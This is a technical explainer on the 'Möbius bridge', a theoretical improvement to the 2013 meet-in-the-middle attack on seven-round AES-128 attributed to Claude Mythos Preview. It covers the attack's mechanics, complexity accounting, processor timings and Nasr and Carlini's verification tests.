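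The resulting table holds about 2^80 multisets. Only about 2^64 of the 2^80 settings of the ten bytes are consistent, but each consistent setting allows about 2^16 middle states, which again gives 2^80. Derbez and colleagues thought this total might fall further, though not below 2^64, because the eight key bytes involved can take all 2^64 values.

The new table takes up 2^82 blocks, 2^47 times fewer than the one from 2010, and computing it takes about as much work as 2^84 encryptions. Memory is no longer the main obstacle, but the attack still needs 2^113 chosen plaintexts to find a right pair.

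Derbez and colleagues reduced the data by reusing another idea from the 2010 paper. They let the two messages differ in two bytes after the first round instead of one. The plaintexts can then vary in eight bytes, so each group can hold 2^64 of them. The number of pairs in a group grows with the square of its size, so each plaintext is in far more pairs. A group of 2^32 plaintexts contains 2^63 pairs, but a group of 2^64 contains 2^127. The attacker now needs only 2^41 groups, or 2^105 plaintexts.

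The looser pattern has two drawbacks. The second difference byte is an eleventh parameter, so the table grows to 2^88 multisets and 2^90 blocks. The filter also lets through far more wrong pairs. Across all the groups, 2^72 pairs meet the ciphertext condition, and on average only one of them is right. Sometimes there is no right pair, so the attack succeeds only about 63 per cent of the time.

### Where 2^99 comes from

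For each of the 2^72 pairs, the attacker has to guess nine key bytes: four at the start, four at the end and the sixth-round key byte. Nine bytes can take 2^72 values, but the pair rules out most of them.

If the pair is right, the four key bytes at the start must turn its difference in four plaintext bytes into a difference in one byte after the first round. Only one guess in 2^24 leaves no difference in the other three bytes of the column, so about 2^8 of the 2^32 possible guesses remain. The same argument leaves about 2^8 guesses for the four key bytes at the end. The sixth-round key byte has no such condition, so the attacker has to try all 2^8 values.

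For each combination, the attacker partly decrypts the set's 256 ciphertexts. This takes five S-box lookups per ciphertext, four in the seventh round and one in the sixth, or 1,280 in total. One full AES-128 encryption uses 160 lookups, 16 in each of its ten rounds, so each combination takes as much work as eight encryptions.

| Factor | Count |
|---|---|
| Pairs left after the ciphertext filter | 2^72 |
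| Guesses for the four key bytes at the start | 2^8 |
| Guesses for the four key bytes at the end | 2^8 |
| Guesses for the sixth-round key byte | 2^8 |
| Encryptions' worth of work for each combination | 2^3 |
| **Total time** | **2^99** |

The exponents add up to 72 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 3 = 99. This total leaves out encrypting the 2^105 chosen plaintexts. For the simpler version of their attack, Derbez and colleagues did count encrypting the data and gave the time as 2^113, although testing the pairs takes only 2^75.

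A match in the table reveals nine key bytes, which leaves 56 bits of an AES-128 key unknown. The nine bytes belong to different round keys, so it is not obvious how to list the 2^56 master keys that fit them. The attacker instead returns to the 2008 attack. He now knows the middle state of the reference message, so he can compute the table entries for other output bytes and use them to find the rest of the last round key. Nasr and Carlini estimate that this step takes no more than about 2^47 encryptions, which is negligible next to 2^99.

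Derbez and colleagues also described a version for an attacker with more memory and less data. The differing bytes can occupy other positions in the state, and each arrangement has its own table. Using 2^8 tables gives each plaintext pair more chances to be useful, so 2^97 plaintexts are enough. Memory rises to 2^98 blocks. The time stays at 2^99 because there are 2^8 times fewer pairs but each takes 2^8 times as much work.

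### The key byte that remained

The sixth-round key byte multiplies the total by 256. The attacker can ignore the byte at the start but not this one, because it does more than change the order of the outputs.

Suppose, for example, that the attacker has worked back from two ciphertexts to the values d4 and 27. He still has to XOR each value with the sixth-round key byte, undo the S-box, and take the difference between the two results, because the table contains these differences.

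| Key byte | After removing it | Difference | After undoing the S-box | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | d4, 27 | f3 | 19, 3d | 24 |
| 01 | d5, 26 | f3 | b5, 23 | 96 |

Before the S-box step, the difference is f3 in both rows, because the key byte cancels out. Afterwards it is 24 in one row and 96 in the other. The attacker therefore has to know the key byte to compute the entry to look up. The 2013 attack tries all 256 values of the byte and builds a new multiset for each.

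Kara's improvement to the 2008 attack had avoided this guess by making the comparison on the other side of the S-box. His table stored differences like the f3 in this example, which the attacker can compute without the key byte. But preparing such a table requires knowing the actual bytes that enter the S-box, not just their differences. This needed no extra parameters in 2008, since the 25 parameters already determined the actual bytes. The later attacks made their tables smaller partly by storing differences and dropping the 25th parameter, so they would have to restore it to use Kara's method.

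Derbez and colleagues did this in one of their eight-round attacks on AES with longer keys, to make more positions in the state usable. They noted that the extra parameter makes the table 256 times larger. Nobody had a way to avoid the guess on seven rounds while keeping the smaller table.

The 2013 paper described its attacks as optimal within the class that Dunkelman and colleagues introduced. Derbez and Fouque automated the search for attacks of this type the same year, and other researchers later extended the approach to nine rounds of AES-192 and ten of AES-256. According to Nasr and Carlini, none of this work improved on 2^99 for seven-round AES-128 with 2^105 chosen plaintexts. All these calculations treat the S-box largely as a fixed table with good statistical properties. Mythos Preview removed the remaining guess by using the formula that the designers used to build the S-box.

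## What did Claude Mythos Preview change in the attack?

The new attack keeps most of the 2013 one. The attacker collects the same 2^105 chosen plaintexts, filters the pairs in the same way and guesses the same eight key bytes in the outer rounds. Each table entry is still computed from eleven parameter bytes. In the 2013 attack, the entry was a multiset of differences, which the attacker could match only by also guessing a sixth-round key byte. Mythos Preview replaced the multiset with a fingerprint that does not depend on that byte, so the attacker computes one fingerprint instead of 256 multisets.

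According to Anthropic, the model named the idea the Möbius bridge. The bridge connects what the table describes on one side of an S-box with what the attacker can compute on the other side.

### Crossing the S-box

The table describes a byte entering the sixth-round S-box. The attacker can work back from the ciphertexts only as far as that S-box's output, and the value obtained there still includes the unknown key byte.

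To cross the gap, the bridge uses the formula behind the S-box. For a byte a,

S(a) = L(a⁻¹) ⊕ 63

where a⁻¹ is the inverse of a in the 256-element field, L is multiplication by the fixed matrix of zeros and ones, and 63 is the constant that completes the affine map. Let s be the value of this byte for the reference message, a its value for one of the other 255 messages, and d their difference, s ⊕ a. The eleven parameters of a table entry determine every d, but not s or a.

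The attacker has S(s) and S(a), each XORed with the key byte. XORing these two values cancels both the key byte and the constant 63. Because L is linear, the result is L(s⁻¹ ⊕ a⁻¹). L is public and reversible, so the attacker can undo it and obtain s⁻¹ ⊕ a⁻¹.

Adding inverses in the field works like adding fractions. In ordinary arithmetic 1/3 + 1/5 = 8/15, which is the sum of the two denominators over their product. In the same way, s⁻¹ ⊕ a⁻¹ equals s ⊕ a divided by s·a. The numerator is d, and since a = s ⊕ d, the denominator is s² ⊕ s·d. Turning the fraction upside down gives the identity that Nasr and Carlini published:

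g = s²·d⁻¹ ⊕ s

Here g is the byte the attacker computes from the ciphertexts, d is the difference that the table entry determines, and s is the reference value, which is unknown on both sides of the attack. The right-hand side is a Möbius transformation of d, a map of the form (pd + q)/(rd + t), which gives the bridge its name.

The bridge avoids the problem that d4 and 27 illustrated in the 2013 attack. The XOR of these two values is f3. Undoing L turns f3 into 84, and the inverse of 84 is 96, so g is 96. The attacker can compute g this way without knowing any key byte. The table below shows a check of the result against two possible key bytes.

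| Key byte | s | d | s²·d⁻¹ | s²·d⁻¹ ⊕ s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 19 | 24 | 8f | 96 |
| 01 | b5 | 96 | 23 | 96 |

The difference d changes with the key byte, but g stays the same. (In the second row d also happens to be 96, but this is a coincidence.)

### A scaling and a shift

The attacker has replaced one unknown byte with another, s, which has a much simpler effect. The attacker's 255 values of g are the inverses of the 255 differences in the correct table entry, each multiplied by s² and then XORed with the same s. The values of g therefore differ from those inverses only by a scaling and a shift, and some quantities do not change when every number in a collection is scaled and shifted in the same way.

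Ordinary numbers show how. For 2, 5 and 11, the ratio

(11 − 2) / (5 − 2)

is 9/3, or 3. Multiplying every number by 4 and adding 7 gives 15, 27 and 51, and the ratio becomes 36/12, which is again 3. The added 7 cancels in the subtractions, and the factor of 4 cancels in the division. The same works in the finite field, with XOR in place of both addition and subtraction. Someone who knew only one of these lists could compute the ratio and compare it with the ratio from the other list, without knowing the 4 or the 7.

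But this only works if the same three numbers are used in the same roles for both the attacker's values and the table's. A different choice from the same list, (5 − 2)/(11 − 2), gives 1/3. The attacker's 255 values and the table's have no common order. The multiset trick of 2010 removed the need to guess the key byte that determines the order, and guessing it again would lose the factor of 256 that the bridge saves.

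One could compute a ratio for every choice of two pairs of values and compare the two complete collections of ratios, which would not depend on the order, but Nasr and Carlini rule this out as too slow because each lookup would involve about 2^29 (half a billion) choices. The attack needs a fingerprint that ignores the order, the scaling and the shift all at once and is still fast to compute, and they describe two.

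### Ratios of power sums

The first fingerprint adds up contributions from all pairs of values, so the order of the values does not matter. Taking the difference within each pair removes the shift. XORing these differences directly would not work, because the total is always zero. Each of the 255 values appears in 254 pairs, an even number, and so cancels out.

Raising each difference to a power before adding prevents this cancellation. Each difference on the attacker's side is s² times the corresponding difference on the table's side, so the sum of the m-th powers, P_m, is s²ᵐ times the table's sum. P_m raised to the power n and P_n raised to the power m therefore both carry a factor of s²ᵐⁿ, and dividing one by the other removes s.

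The three differences between the numbers 2, 5 and 11 are 3, 6 and 9. They add up to 18, and their squares add up to 126. Squaring the first sum and dividing by the second gives 324/126, or 18/7. After the scaling and shift, the differences are 12, 24 and 36. They add up to 72 and their squares to 2,016, so the ratio is 72²/2,016, which is again 18/7. This time the order of the numbers doesn't affect the result.

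In the AES field, a single ratio is only one byte, but a table with 2^88 entries needs a much longer fingerprint. Only 15 exponents give useful, distinct sums, because the others either merge different bytes or repeat information from a related exponent. Nasr and Carlini combine 13 of the sums into 12 ratios, which make a 12-byte fingerprint.

### A canonical form

The second fingerprint removes the scaling and shift by converting each collection to a standard form. With ordinary numbers, one could subtract the smallest from all of them and then divide by the smallest nonzero result. The list 2, 5, 11 becomes 0, 3, 9 and then 0, 1, 3. The list 15, 27, 51 becomes 0, 12, 36 and then also 0, 1, 3. Each side can do this on its own, and the results agree if the two lists differ only by a scaling and a shift.

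The attack finds its scale and shift from sums, because a finite field has no meaningful smallest element. The scale comes from the sum of the seventh powers of all pairwise differences, which the shift does not affect. If this sum is zero, both sides use the next exponent in a shared list. The shift comes from the XOR of all 255 values. Because 255 is odd, XORing every value with a constant also XORs the total with that constant.

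The attack first condenses the 255 values into a string of 256 bits, one for each possible byte. Each bit records whether that byte occurs an odd number of times, so the order of the values does not matter. Scaling and shifting the values only moves the bits to new positions, so the attack can produce the canonical form with a single rearrangement of the bits instead of applying the scale and shift to each value. Nasr and Carlini call this method χ-canonicalization, after their symbol for the string.

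It gives the same result for all 65,280 possible combinations of scale and shift in the field. This covers more combinations than the attack needs, since the real scale is always the square of the real shift. About 2^240 distinct canonical strings remain possible, and each table entry stores only the first 13 bytes of one.

The final attack uses this second fingerprint. Once the attacker has accumulated the 255 values, finishing the fingerprint takes about 15 table lookups, compared with about 160 for the ratios. It can also be longer than the ratio fingerprint, because the power sums support at most about 14 bytes.

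### Zeros and false matches

The identity fails when a message's byte is zero, or when it equals s and so makes d zero, because zero has no inverse and the S-box's inversion step leaves it unchanged. On average, this happens for about two of the 255 messages. In each case, either the attacker's value is 0 and the formula gives s, or the reverse.

The fingerprints still agree if the number of exceptions is even, because their effects cancel, but not if it is odd, which happens about half the time. Nasr and Carlini handle the odd case by adding an extra zero to each collection and computing a second fingerprint. The extra zero changes the number of exceptions from odd to even. The table then has twice as many entries, 2^89, and the attacker looks up both fingerprints. The attack misses a right pair only when s itself is zero, which happens one time in 256, and slightly more data makes up for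 the loss.

The extra zero is another reason to prefer the canonical form. The zero makes several of the power sums depend on each other, so the 12-byte fingerprint carries only about 85 bits of information. The attack needs about 91 bits to keep false matches rare enough.

Even with the canonical form, roughly one wrong lookup in 4,096 matches an entry by chance. Each entry therefore also stores the parameters that produced it. After a match, the attacker uses those parameters to rebuild the full list of differences and works out which s would connect it to his own values. He then checks whether that s turns one collection into the other, a test that a wrong match has practically no chance of passing.

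For the right match, the attacker can also recover the sixth-round key byte by applying the S-box to s and XORing the result with his value for the reference message. The bridge only saves him from guessing this byte before every lookup. As *An improved attack on 7-round AES* points out, the byte is still part of the key.

### Why the bridge alone gained nothing

The bridge cuts the number of guesses by a factor of 256, but computing its fingerprint in the simplest way would make the complete attack somewhat slower than the one from 2013. The power-sum version needs 13 different powers of the difference between each pair of values, and 255 values form 32,385 pairs. Each guess would therefore take about 2^19 operations, roughly 400 times the 1,280 lookups that the 2013 attack needs to build one multiset.

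Mythos Preview found several ways to bring the cost down:

- **Fewer sums.** Each sum over pairs can be rewritten as a short formula in sums over single values, so the work grows with 255 instead of 32,385. A small precomputed table holds all 30 of the powers required for each byte in one row, and the attacker XORs one row per value into a running total. This reduces the cost to about 1,690 lookups, not far above the 1,280 of the earlier attack.
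- **A better order of guesses.** For each of the four key bytes at the end of the cipher, the differences in a pair usually leave two closely related candidates. The attacker goes through the combinations so that only one byte changes at a time, which usually means repeating one S-box lookup per ciphertext instead of four. The cost falls to 973.
- **Stored partial results.** The attacker decrypts under each candidate key byte once, saves the results and reuses them in every combination that contains the byte, which leaves 540 lookups.
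- **The canonical form.** Using it in place of the ratios of power sums reduces the total to 395, and looking up its scale and shift in another small table reduces it to 388.

The first saving is by far the largest. It alone makes the bridge worthwhile, because the attacker does about a third more work per guess but makes 256 times fewer guesses. Computing the large table in an order that changes one byte at a time also reduces the work for each difference from about 20 S-box lookups to about one.

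### Why it removes only one byte

The attacker still guesses eight key bytes. Removing another guess with a second bridge would make the attack faster again, but Nasr and Carlini argue that this trick cannot do so. The sixth-round key byte is the last unknown before the point where the attacker compares his values with the table, and a single S-box separates it from that point. Every other unknown byte affects that point through at least one column mixing, after which the two sides no longer differ by just a scaling and a shift.

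Mythos Preview had run into the same obstacle earlier in the session that produced the bridge. Anthropic's *Mythos Preview’s Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026), a record that the model edited for clarity, describes Mythos Preview's attempts to follow the cross-ratio through the cipher. The cross-ratio is computed from four values and does not change under any Möbius transformation. Key additions and field inversion leave it unchanged, as does column mixing when only one of the four bytes in the column varies.

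Column mixing does not preserve the cross-ratio when several bytes vary, and the linear part of the S-box, L, almost completely scrambles it. The cross-ratio can take 254 values, so an observer who knows nothing about it has 7.99 bits of uncertainty. For most of the starting values the model tested, someone who knew the cross-ratio before one pass through L would still have 7.97 bits of uncertainty about it afterward. The model found exact structure for two rounds but not for more.

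The S-box applies inversion first and L second, so an attacker working backward from the ciphertext reaches L first. This is why L does not stop the bridge. By that point, XORing two values has removed the key byte, and the attacker can undo L exactly. He could not do this at an S-box deeper in the cipher, where he does not know the values on either side.

### Why it needs all 255 values

The fingerprint has to use all 255 values because their order is unknown. Using only 20 or 30 would take much less computation, since most of the remaining work is processing the values one at a time. But the attacker's list and the table's list match up differently for each value of the unguessed key byte, and Nasr and Carlini show that combining these rearrangements can produce every possible ordering of 255 items. A fingerprint that works for every value of the key byte must therefore give the same answer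 for every ordering, which is impossible if it reads some positions and skips others.

This argument depends on leaving that key byte unguessed. In an appendix, Nasr and Carlini describe a version of the attack that does guess it. The two lists then have a common order, so the attacker can use simple ratios like the one for 2, 5 and 11, computed from 16 of the 255 values. The attacker must again guess nine key bytes. This version needs less data but takes longer to run.

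### How new is the idea?

Nasr and Carlini present the bridge as the output-side counterpart of the multiset trick. Both let the attacker avoid guessing a key byte next to the middle rounds by comparing something the byte cannot change. The multiset trick would work with any S-box, while the bridge works only because the AES S-box is built on field inversion.

The mathematics is not difficult. The formula for the S-box has been public since the 1990s, and the central identity takes a few lines of algebra with fractions. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, by an outside cryptographer, found "no wildly new mathematical results here", which seems right. The ingredients were familiar, but researchers had worked on this family of attacks for years without publishing the combination. The attack also needed an efficient way to compute the fingerprint, because the identity saves no work without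 one.

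## Where do the figures 200 and 800 come from?

The figures 200 and 800 describe two versions of the attack, although Anthropic attributed the difference to different ways of measuring the runtime. The first version uses the Möbius bridge and the one shortcut that keeps the bridge from requiring too much computation. The second adds all the other shortcuts. Both figures come from theoretical operation counts.

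### Counting in table lookups

Nasr and Carlini convert everything the attacker does into lookups in 256-entry tables and divide the total by 160, the number of S-box lookups in one AES-128 encryption. They count column mixing and the derivation of round keys as zero lookups. Derbez and colleagues used the same rule in 2013, so the new totals can be compared with their 2^99. Researchers have not agreed on how to count a partial round, and they agree even less on how to count other work, such as storing results in a hash table.

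The rule understates the work of an attack that does a lot besides lookups. A real processor needs time to undo column mixing and to rearrange the 256 bits of the canonical form, but neither adds to the count. Every lookup also counts the same, whether it returns one byte from the S-box or the 40-byte row that the new attack XORs into its running total. On the other hand, the rule overstates the work of ordinary S-box lookups, because a modern processor can do 16 of them with one vector instruction.

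The choice of 160 as the divisor does not affect the speed-up. The shortened cipher has only seven rounds, so one could argue for dividing by 112 instead. That would raise both attacks' totals by half a bit and leave their ratio unchanged. The ratio does depend on whether a lookup in the new attack takes as much work as a lookup in the old one.

### From 2^99 to 2^91.4 and 2^89.3

The 2013 attack takes 2^96 steps of 1,280 lookups each, or 2^99 encryptions. The bridge reduces the number of steps to 2^88. This factor of 256 does not depend on how one measures the work. If a step still took 1,280 lookups, T would be 2^91.

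The new step takes more lookups than the old step's 1,280. For each of the 255 values, the attacker makes four lookups to undo the seventh round, one to undo the linear part of the S-box and one to fetch a row of powers. Turning the accumulated sums into a fingerprint takes another 160, so a step takes 255 × 6 + 160 = 1,690 lookups. T is then 2^88 × 1,690/160, or about 2^91.4. The speed-up is 256 × 1,280/1,690, or about 194, which Anthropic rounded to 200.

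With the other shortcuts and the canonical form, a step takes about 395 lookups, so T is 2^89.3 and the speed-up is 830.

| Version | Lookups per value | Lookups to finish | Lookups per step | T | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 attack (2^96 steps) | 5 | – | 1,280 | 2^99 | 1 |
| Bridge, computed pair by pair | 6 | about 2^19 | about 2^19 | 2^99.7 | 0.6 |
| With fewer sums | 6 | 160 | 1,690 | 2^91.4 | 194 |
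| With a better order of guesses | 3.19 | 160 | 973 | 2^90.6 | 337 |
| With stored partial results | 1.49 | 160 | 540 | 2^89.75 | 607 |
| With the canonical form | 1.49 | 15 | 395 | 2^89.3 | 830 |

Nasr and Carlini suggest that readers who distrust the more detailed count use 2^91.4. The later savings rely on stored results and wide XORs, which the convention counts least precisely. The choice of fingerprint hardly affects this more cautious figure. With the canonical form and none of the other shortcuts, a step takes 1,545 lookups and the speed-up is 212.

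Neither figure includes the work of building the large table. That work can reasonably be listed separately because the table does not depend on the key and an attacker could reuse it against other targets. In the 2013 attack, building the table was also negligible next to the search, but in the new attack it takes 2^88.7 encryptions, about two thirds as many as the search. Including this work brings the total to about 2^90 and reduces the speed-up from 830 to about 500.

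### Timings on real processors

Nobody can run either attack in full, so Nasr and Carlini timed the two steps that each attack repeats. The first step computes a table entry, and the second tests one guess of the eight outer key bytes. In the 2013 attack, the second step includes trying all 256 values of the sixth-round key byte. They measured both steps in cycles, the ticks of the processor's clock, and multiplied each measurement by the number of times the step is repeated.

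| | New attack | 2013 attack with the new optimisations | Original 2013 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles per table entry | 376 | 287 | 11,493 |
| Cycles per guess of eight key bytes | 649 | 117,141 | 371,236 |
| Total cycles | 2^98.0 | 2^104.84 | 2^106.50 |
| Advantage of the new attack | – | 2^6.84 (about 115) | 2^8.50 (about 360) |

(For the 2013 attack they multiplied by 2^80 table entries, although the version with 2^105 plaintexts has 2^88. Correcting this changes the totals by less than 0.05 bits.)

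The new attack measured 360 times faster than the original 2013 attack, which is within the announced range but well below 800. The largest reason for the shortfall is that the measured totals include building the table. For the search alone, the cycle counts give a ratio of about 570. The timed program also doesn't use the stored partial results, so it makes 1,538 lookups per step, about four times the fully optimised count. Vector instructions make up for much of this. The new attack's lookups average 0.42 cycles each, compared with 0.95 in the 2013 loop.

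An ordinary software encryption took 195.7 cycles on the same machine. At that rate, the original 2013 attack comes to 2^98.9 encryptions, almost exactly its designers' count of 2^99. The new attack comes to 2^90.4, about twice its count, mostly because the counting convention leaves out the table.

Processors with built-in AES instructions encrypt much faster, at 5.63 cycles per block. At that speed, the new attack takes as long as 2^95.5 encryptions, and the old one as long as about 2^104. The ratio between them stays the same, but both attacks look weaker compared with brute force, which can use those instructions for every trial.

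### The like-for-like comparison

Some of Mythos Preview's shortcuts don't depend on the bridge, so the 2013 attack can use them too. Going through its guesses in a better order and reusing partial decryptions makes its search about three times faster, and each table entry takes 40 times less work. Once both attacks have these improvements, the remaining difference comes from the bridge. It is counted as a factor of about 256 because the bridge removes a key byte with 256 possible values. The announced figure of 800 is higher because it compares an optimised new attack with an unoptimised old one.

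The measured factor of 115 is lower than even the 200 because the bridge's fingerprint takes more computation than a multiset, both in the search and in the table. Building the table also now takes more than a third of the total time, because the search is so much shorter.

The figure of 115 may be somewhat low. The separate cycle counts for the search give a ratio of 180. But when Nasr and Carlini alternated between the two programs to cancel out changes in clock speed, they measured a ratio of 277, with a range from 224 to 341. Using 277 would raise the overall advantage to about 175.

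Complete attacks could be timed only on a small AES-like cipher with a 24-bit key. The new attack recovered a key in 38 seconds on average, compared with 680 for the optimised 2013 attack and 757 for the original. This made it 18 to 20 times faster, in a cipher where the bridge avoids guessing a value with only 64 possibilities. It was about 10 times faster after including the time to build the table, spread over 50 keys.

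The figure of 360 measures how much the seven-round search has improved since 2013, while 115 is a better estimate of how much the bridge itself contributes.

### Is the speed-up real?

The outside cryptographer who had called the attack a small increment in knowledge also questioned the speed-up. He wrote that since nobody can carry out 2^89 operations, the result is an analysis on paper, which might or might not produce a faster attack once someone had worked out all the details. Cryptographers do worry about mistakes in such analyses. Aumasson, who considers the AES result noteworthy, expects language models to find errors in the complexity estimates of published attacks.

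The timings partly resolve this doubt, because the inner loops exist as working programs and the new one is faster by roughly the factor expected from the count. But each measurement involved at most 2^26 operations, and the totals assume that the work per repetition stays the same over 2^88 repetitions.

They also cannot include the time needed to search a table of 2^89 entries. No such table exists, and a single read from one could easily take longer than the 649 cycles of computation before it. Even if these reads took most of the time, the new attack would keep most of its advantage. It looks up two fingerprints in each of its 2^88 steps, or 2^89 in all, while the 2013 attack makes 2^96 lookups, 128 times as many. An improvement of about a hundredfold in the search therefore seems fairly safe, but the case for 800 is much weaker.

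### The data still costs more than the search

A more serious qualification is that T leaves out data and memory. The attack needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, the same as the 2013 attack and far more than T. The new table has twice as many entries, but each takes about 26 bytes instead of 64, so memory falls only from 2^90 blocks to roughly 2^89.7. Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that the attack has not improved when measured by the largest of T, data and memory, which is data in both attacks.

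Leurent and Pernot count encrypting the plaintexts as part of an attack's time. Under that rule, both attacks take about 2^105, and the new one is less than two per cent faster.

The defender does those encryptions, but the attacker still has to sort the ciphertexts to find the pairs worth testing, and neither 2^99 nor 2^89.3 includes that work. Even at one lookup per ciphertext, sorting would take as much work as 2^97.7 encryptions, more than 300 times as much as the new search. With sorting included in both totals, the new attack would be only about 3.5 times faster than the old one. The bridge removes most of the work from the search, which already took less work than collecting the data.

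### The balanced variant

Nasr and Carlini therefore also describe a version that minimizes the largest of the attack's data, time and memory requirements. It extends the many-table version of the 2013 attack to 480 tables, which reduces the data to 2^96.1 plaintexts. The time rises to 2^96.3, which in this version includes sorting the ciphertexts and building the tables. The attacker discards each table before building the next, so most of the memory, also 2^96.1, stores ciphertexts.

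In the many-table version of 2013, the largest requirement was time, at 2^99. The new variant lowers the largest requirement to 2^96.3, a factor of about 6.5, with the same 63 per cent chance of success. The improvement may be a factor of nearly 20, because Sun and colleagues give the older version's time as 2^99 + 2^100.

With the 2013 multisets in all 480 tables, the largest complexity would be 2^99.2, slightly worse than before, so the gain does not come from the extra tables. The canonical form lowers the complexity to 2^97.6. The rest of the gain comes from the fingerprint that reads only 16 values and takes less work to compute. This fingerprint also relies on the bridge.

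This variant also assumes that a wrong guess matches a stored fingerprint no more often than chance. Nasr and Carlini tested this on real AES down to match probabilities of 2^-62, but the attack relies on 2^-96. They also give a version with a longer fingerprint, which does not need the assumption. Its largest complexity is 2^96.9, which reduces the gain from 6.5 to about 4.3. As with the main attack, they counted the work of going through the tables but did not carry it out.

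### Changes to the record since July

On 29 July, the day after the announcement, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, which improves the same 2013 attack and also exploits the field inversion inside the S-box. It uses the cross-ratio, a quantity computed from four values that stays the same when all four are inverted, to match sets of related texts more efficiently. This saves time and memory both in building the table and in the search. The abstract does not quantify the savings, so we cannot tell from it which attack is faster. The paper also contains two other techniques and new results on three and four rounds, so the team probably began before seeing Anthropic's paper.

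In late August, Sun and colleagues presented a table of the best attacks on AES that still listed the 2013 attack for seven rounds and omitted Mythos Preview's. The omission is probably not a judgement on the new result, because the table also omits the attack by Bao and colleagues, although Eik List is an author of both works. Anthropic has listed one edit to its announcement, which corrected an academic affiliation on 29 July and did not change the figures.

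On 20 November, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) reported in *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* that AI agents had taken 9.17 seconds on a laptop to find a collision in a hash function built with seven-round AES-128. A hash function turns a message into a short digest, and a collision is a pair of different messages with the same digest. This kind of hash function has no secret key, so the attacker can compute every intermediate value. The result therefore does not change how hard it is to recover an unknown key from seven-round AES-128.

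## How can an attack that cannot be run be checked, and who has checked it?

The attack needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, which is too many to collect, so nobody can confirm it by running it to recover a key. Nasr and Carlini tested its parts separately and ran a scaled-down version on a much smaller cipher. They needed to show that a correct guess matches its entry in the table, that wrong guesses almost never match one, and that all the steps work together.

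The checks did not cover how the attacker collects plaintexts and filters pairs, because both steps are unchanged from the 2013 attack. The chance that a pair follows the required pattern of differences comes from a standard model that treats the rounds as independent, and nobody can verify that model at probabilities this small. An error in the model would weaken the 2013 attack too, so it would hardly affect the comparison between the two.

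Mythos Preview produced both the attack and the arguments that it is correct. Nasr and Carlini designed the numerical tests and asked a language model to carry them out. A misunderstanding by the model could therefore have affected both the attack and its tests. This is less of a concern for tests that recover a key, since anyone can confirm the key by encrypting a block with it.

### Does a correct guess always match?

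The identity behind the bridge is the easiest part to check. It involves only two unknown bytes, so a computer can try all 65,536 combinations in an instant.

Less obviously, the attacker's differences and the table's must be taken from the same reference message. Choosing another reference XORs a constant into every difference, and because the attack then inverts the differences, the fingerprint changes. The attacker computed the table before he had any data, so he could not have matched its reference to the data. If he had to try all 256 messages in the set as the reference, he would lose everything the bridge saves.

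Nasr and Carlini show that the correct table entry automatically has the right reference message. Eight of the eleven parameter bytes behind each entry are values that one particular message takes inside the cipher, and the entry's differences are measured from that message. The entry that should match is the one whose eight bytes equal those of the attacker's own reference message under the secret key.

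They also measured how often the two sides agree on the real cipher, using the shorter fingerprint of their balanced variant. Across 300 million right pairs, the fingerprints always agreed except in the known cases involving zero. The basic form of that fingerprint detected 89.249 per cent of the pairs, and the formula predicts 89.251 per cent.

These tests cover only correct guesses. A fingerprint that gave the same value for every list would also pass them, but it would be useless because every wrong guess would match too.

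### How often do unrelated lists share a fingerprint?

A 12-byte fingerprint can hold 96 bits of information, but it holds less if some bytes depend on others. To test for this, Nasr and Carlini generated three billion random lists of 255 bytes and computed the ratio fingerprint of each. They counted how many pairs of fingerprints matched in the first byte, the first two bytes and so on.

Three billion lists form about 4.5 × 10^18 pairs, enough to observe chance agreements in up to seven bytes. If the bytes are independent, about 64 pairs should agree in all of the first seven, and exactly 64 did.

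The version of the fingerprint with the extra zero failed the same test. About 130,000 pairs agreed in the first seven bytes, about 2,000 times the expected number, because the first six bytes almost determine the seventh. When a list has an even number of values, five of the power sums share a common factor, so the ratios built from them are related. From this, Nasr and Carlini estimated that this fingerprint carries only 85 bits. They did not measure its last four bytes, so the true figure could be lower.

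With 85 bits, a wrong lookup would match about eight entries on average. Rejecting each match takes about 2,000 table lookups, while a step of the optimised search takes about 395. Rejecting the false matches would therefore have taken far more work than the search itself.

Nasr and Carlini measured the canonical form, which the final attack uses, in the same way. Its bytes are not perfectly uniform, so each should carry about 7.79 bits instead of eight. For lists of 255 values, the results for up to six bytes were within 0.015 bits of that prediction. The extra zero removes about 0.7 bits, all from the first byte, because the attack then has two candidate strings and keeps the smaller one. Extrapolating to the 13 bytes that the table stores gives 101.2 bits without the zero and 100.6 with it. About 97 bits would be enough to limit false matches to one lookup in 256.

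The extrapolation matters because agreements in more than seven bytes are too rare to count, even with three billion lists. The worst part of the defect in the ratio fingerprint appeared only at the seventh byte. A similar defect further along the canonical form would not have shown up in this test.

### Four billion guesses for one key

The next experiment used real AES and examined all 13 bytes. Nasr and Carlini fixed a random AES-128 key and computed the correct table entry's fingerprint from the true values inside the cipher. They then tried all 2^32 values of the four last-round key bytes that the attacker has to guess, keeping everything else correct, and only the right value matched. They ran this test once for each type of fingerprint, with one key each time.

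The lack of false matches is weak evidence by itself. Even if the fingerprint carried only 50 bits, comparing four billion guesses with a single entry would be very unlikely to produce a false match. The ratio fingerprint with the extra zero also produced no false match in this test, despite its defect.

The near misses are more informative. Nasr and Carlini measured how often each byte of a wrong fingerprint happened to agree with the correct one. From those rates they predicted how many wrong guesses would agree in several bytes at once if the bytes varied independently. For the canonical form, the counts were:

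| Bytes that differ from the correct fingerprint | Wrong guesses observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 13 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 of 13 | 591 | 607 |
| 10 of 13 | 64,163 | 64,671 |
| 11 of 13 | 4,662,661 | 4,663,300 |
| 12 of 13 | 203,933,208 | 203,930,339 |
| 13 of 13 | 4,086,306,670 | 4,086,308,376 |

The differences are no larger than expected by chance, and every wrong guess differed in at least eight bytes. With the ratio fingerprint, Nasr and Carlini also looked separately at the 1,020 guesses that had only one key byte wrong. These would have been the most likely to resemble the right answer if the cipher scrambled too little between the guess and the fingerprint. Each differed in at least 11 of the 12 bytes.

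This experiment compared every guess with a single table entry. In another, Nasr and Carlini computed 2^36 genuine entries for seven-round AES-128 and looked up the fingerprints of 2^34 wrong guesses. They found no match in effectively 2^70 comparisons. The attack relies on a wrong guess matching a given entry with a probability of only about 2^-101, so their test falls short of that level by a factor of about 2^31.

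### A cipher small enough to break

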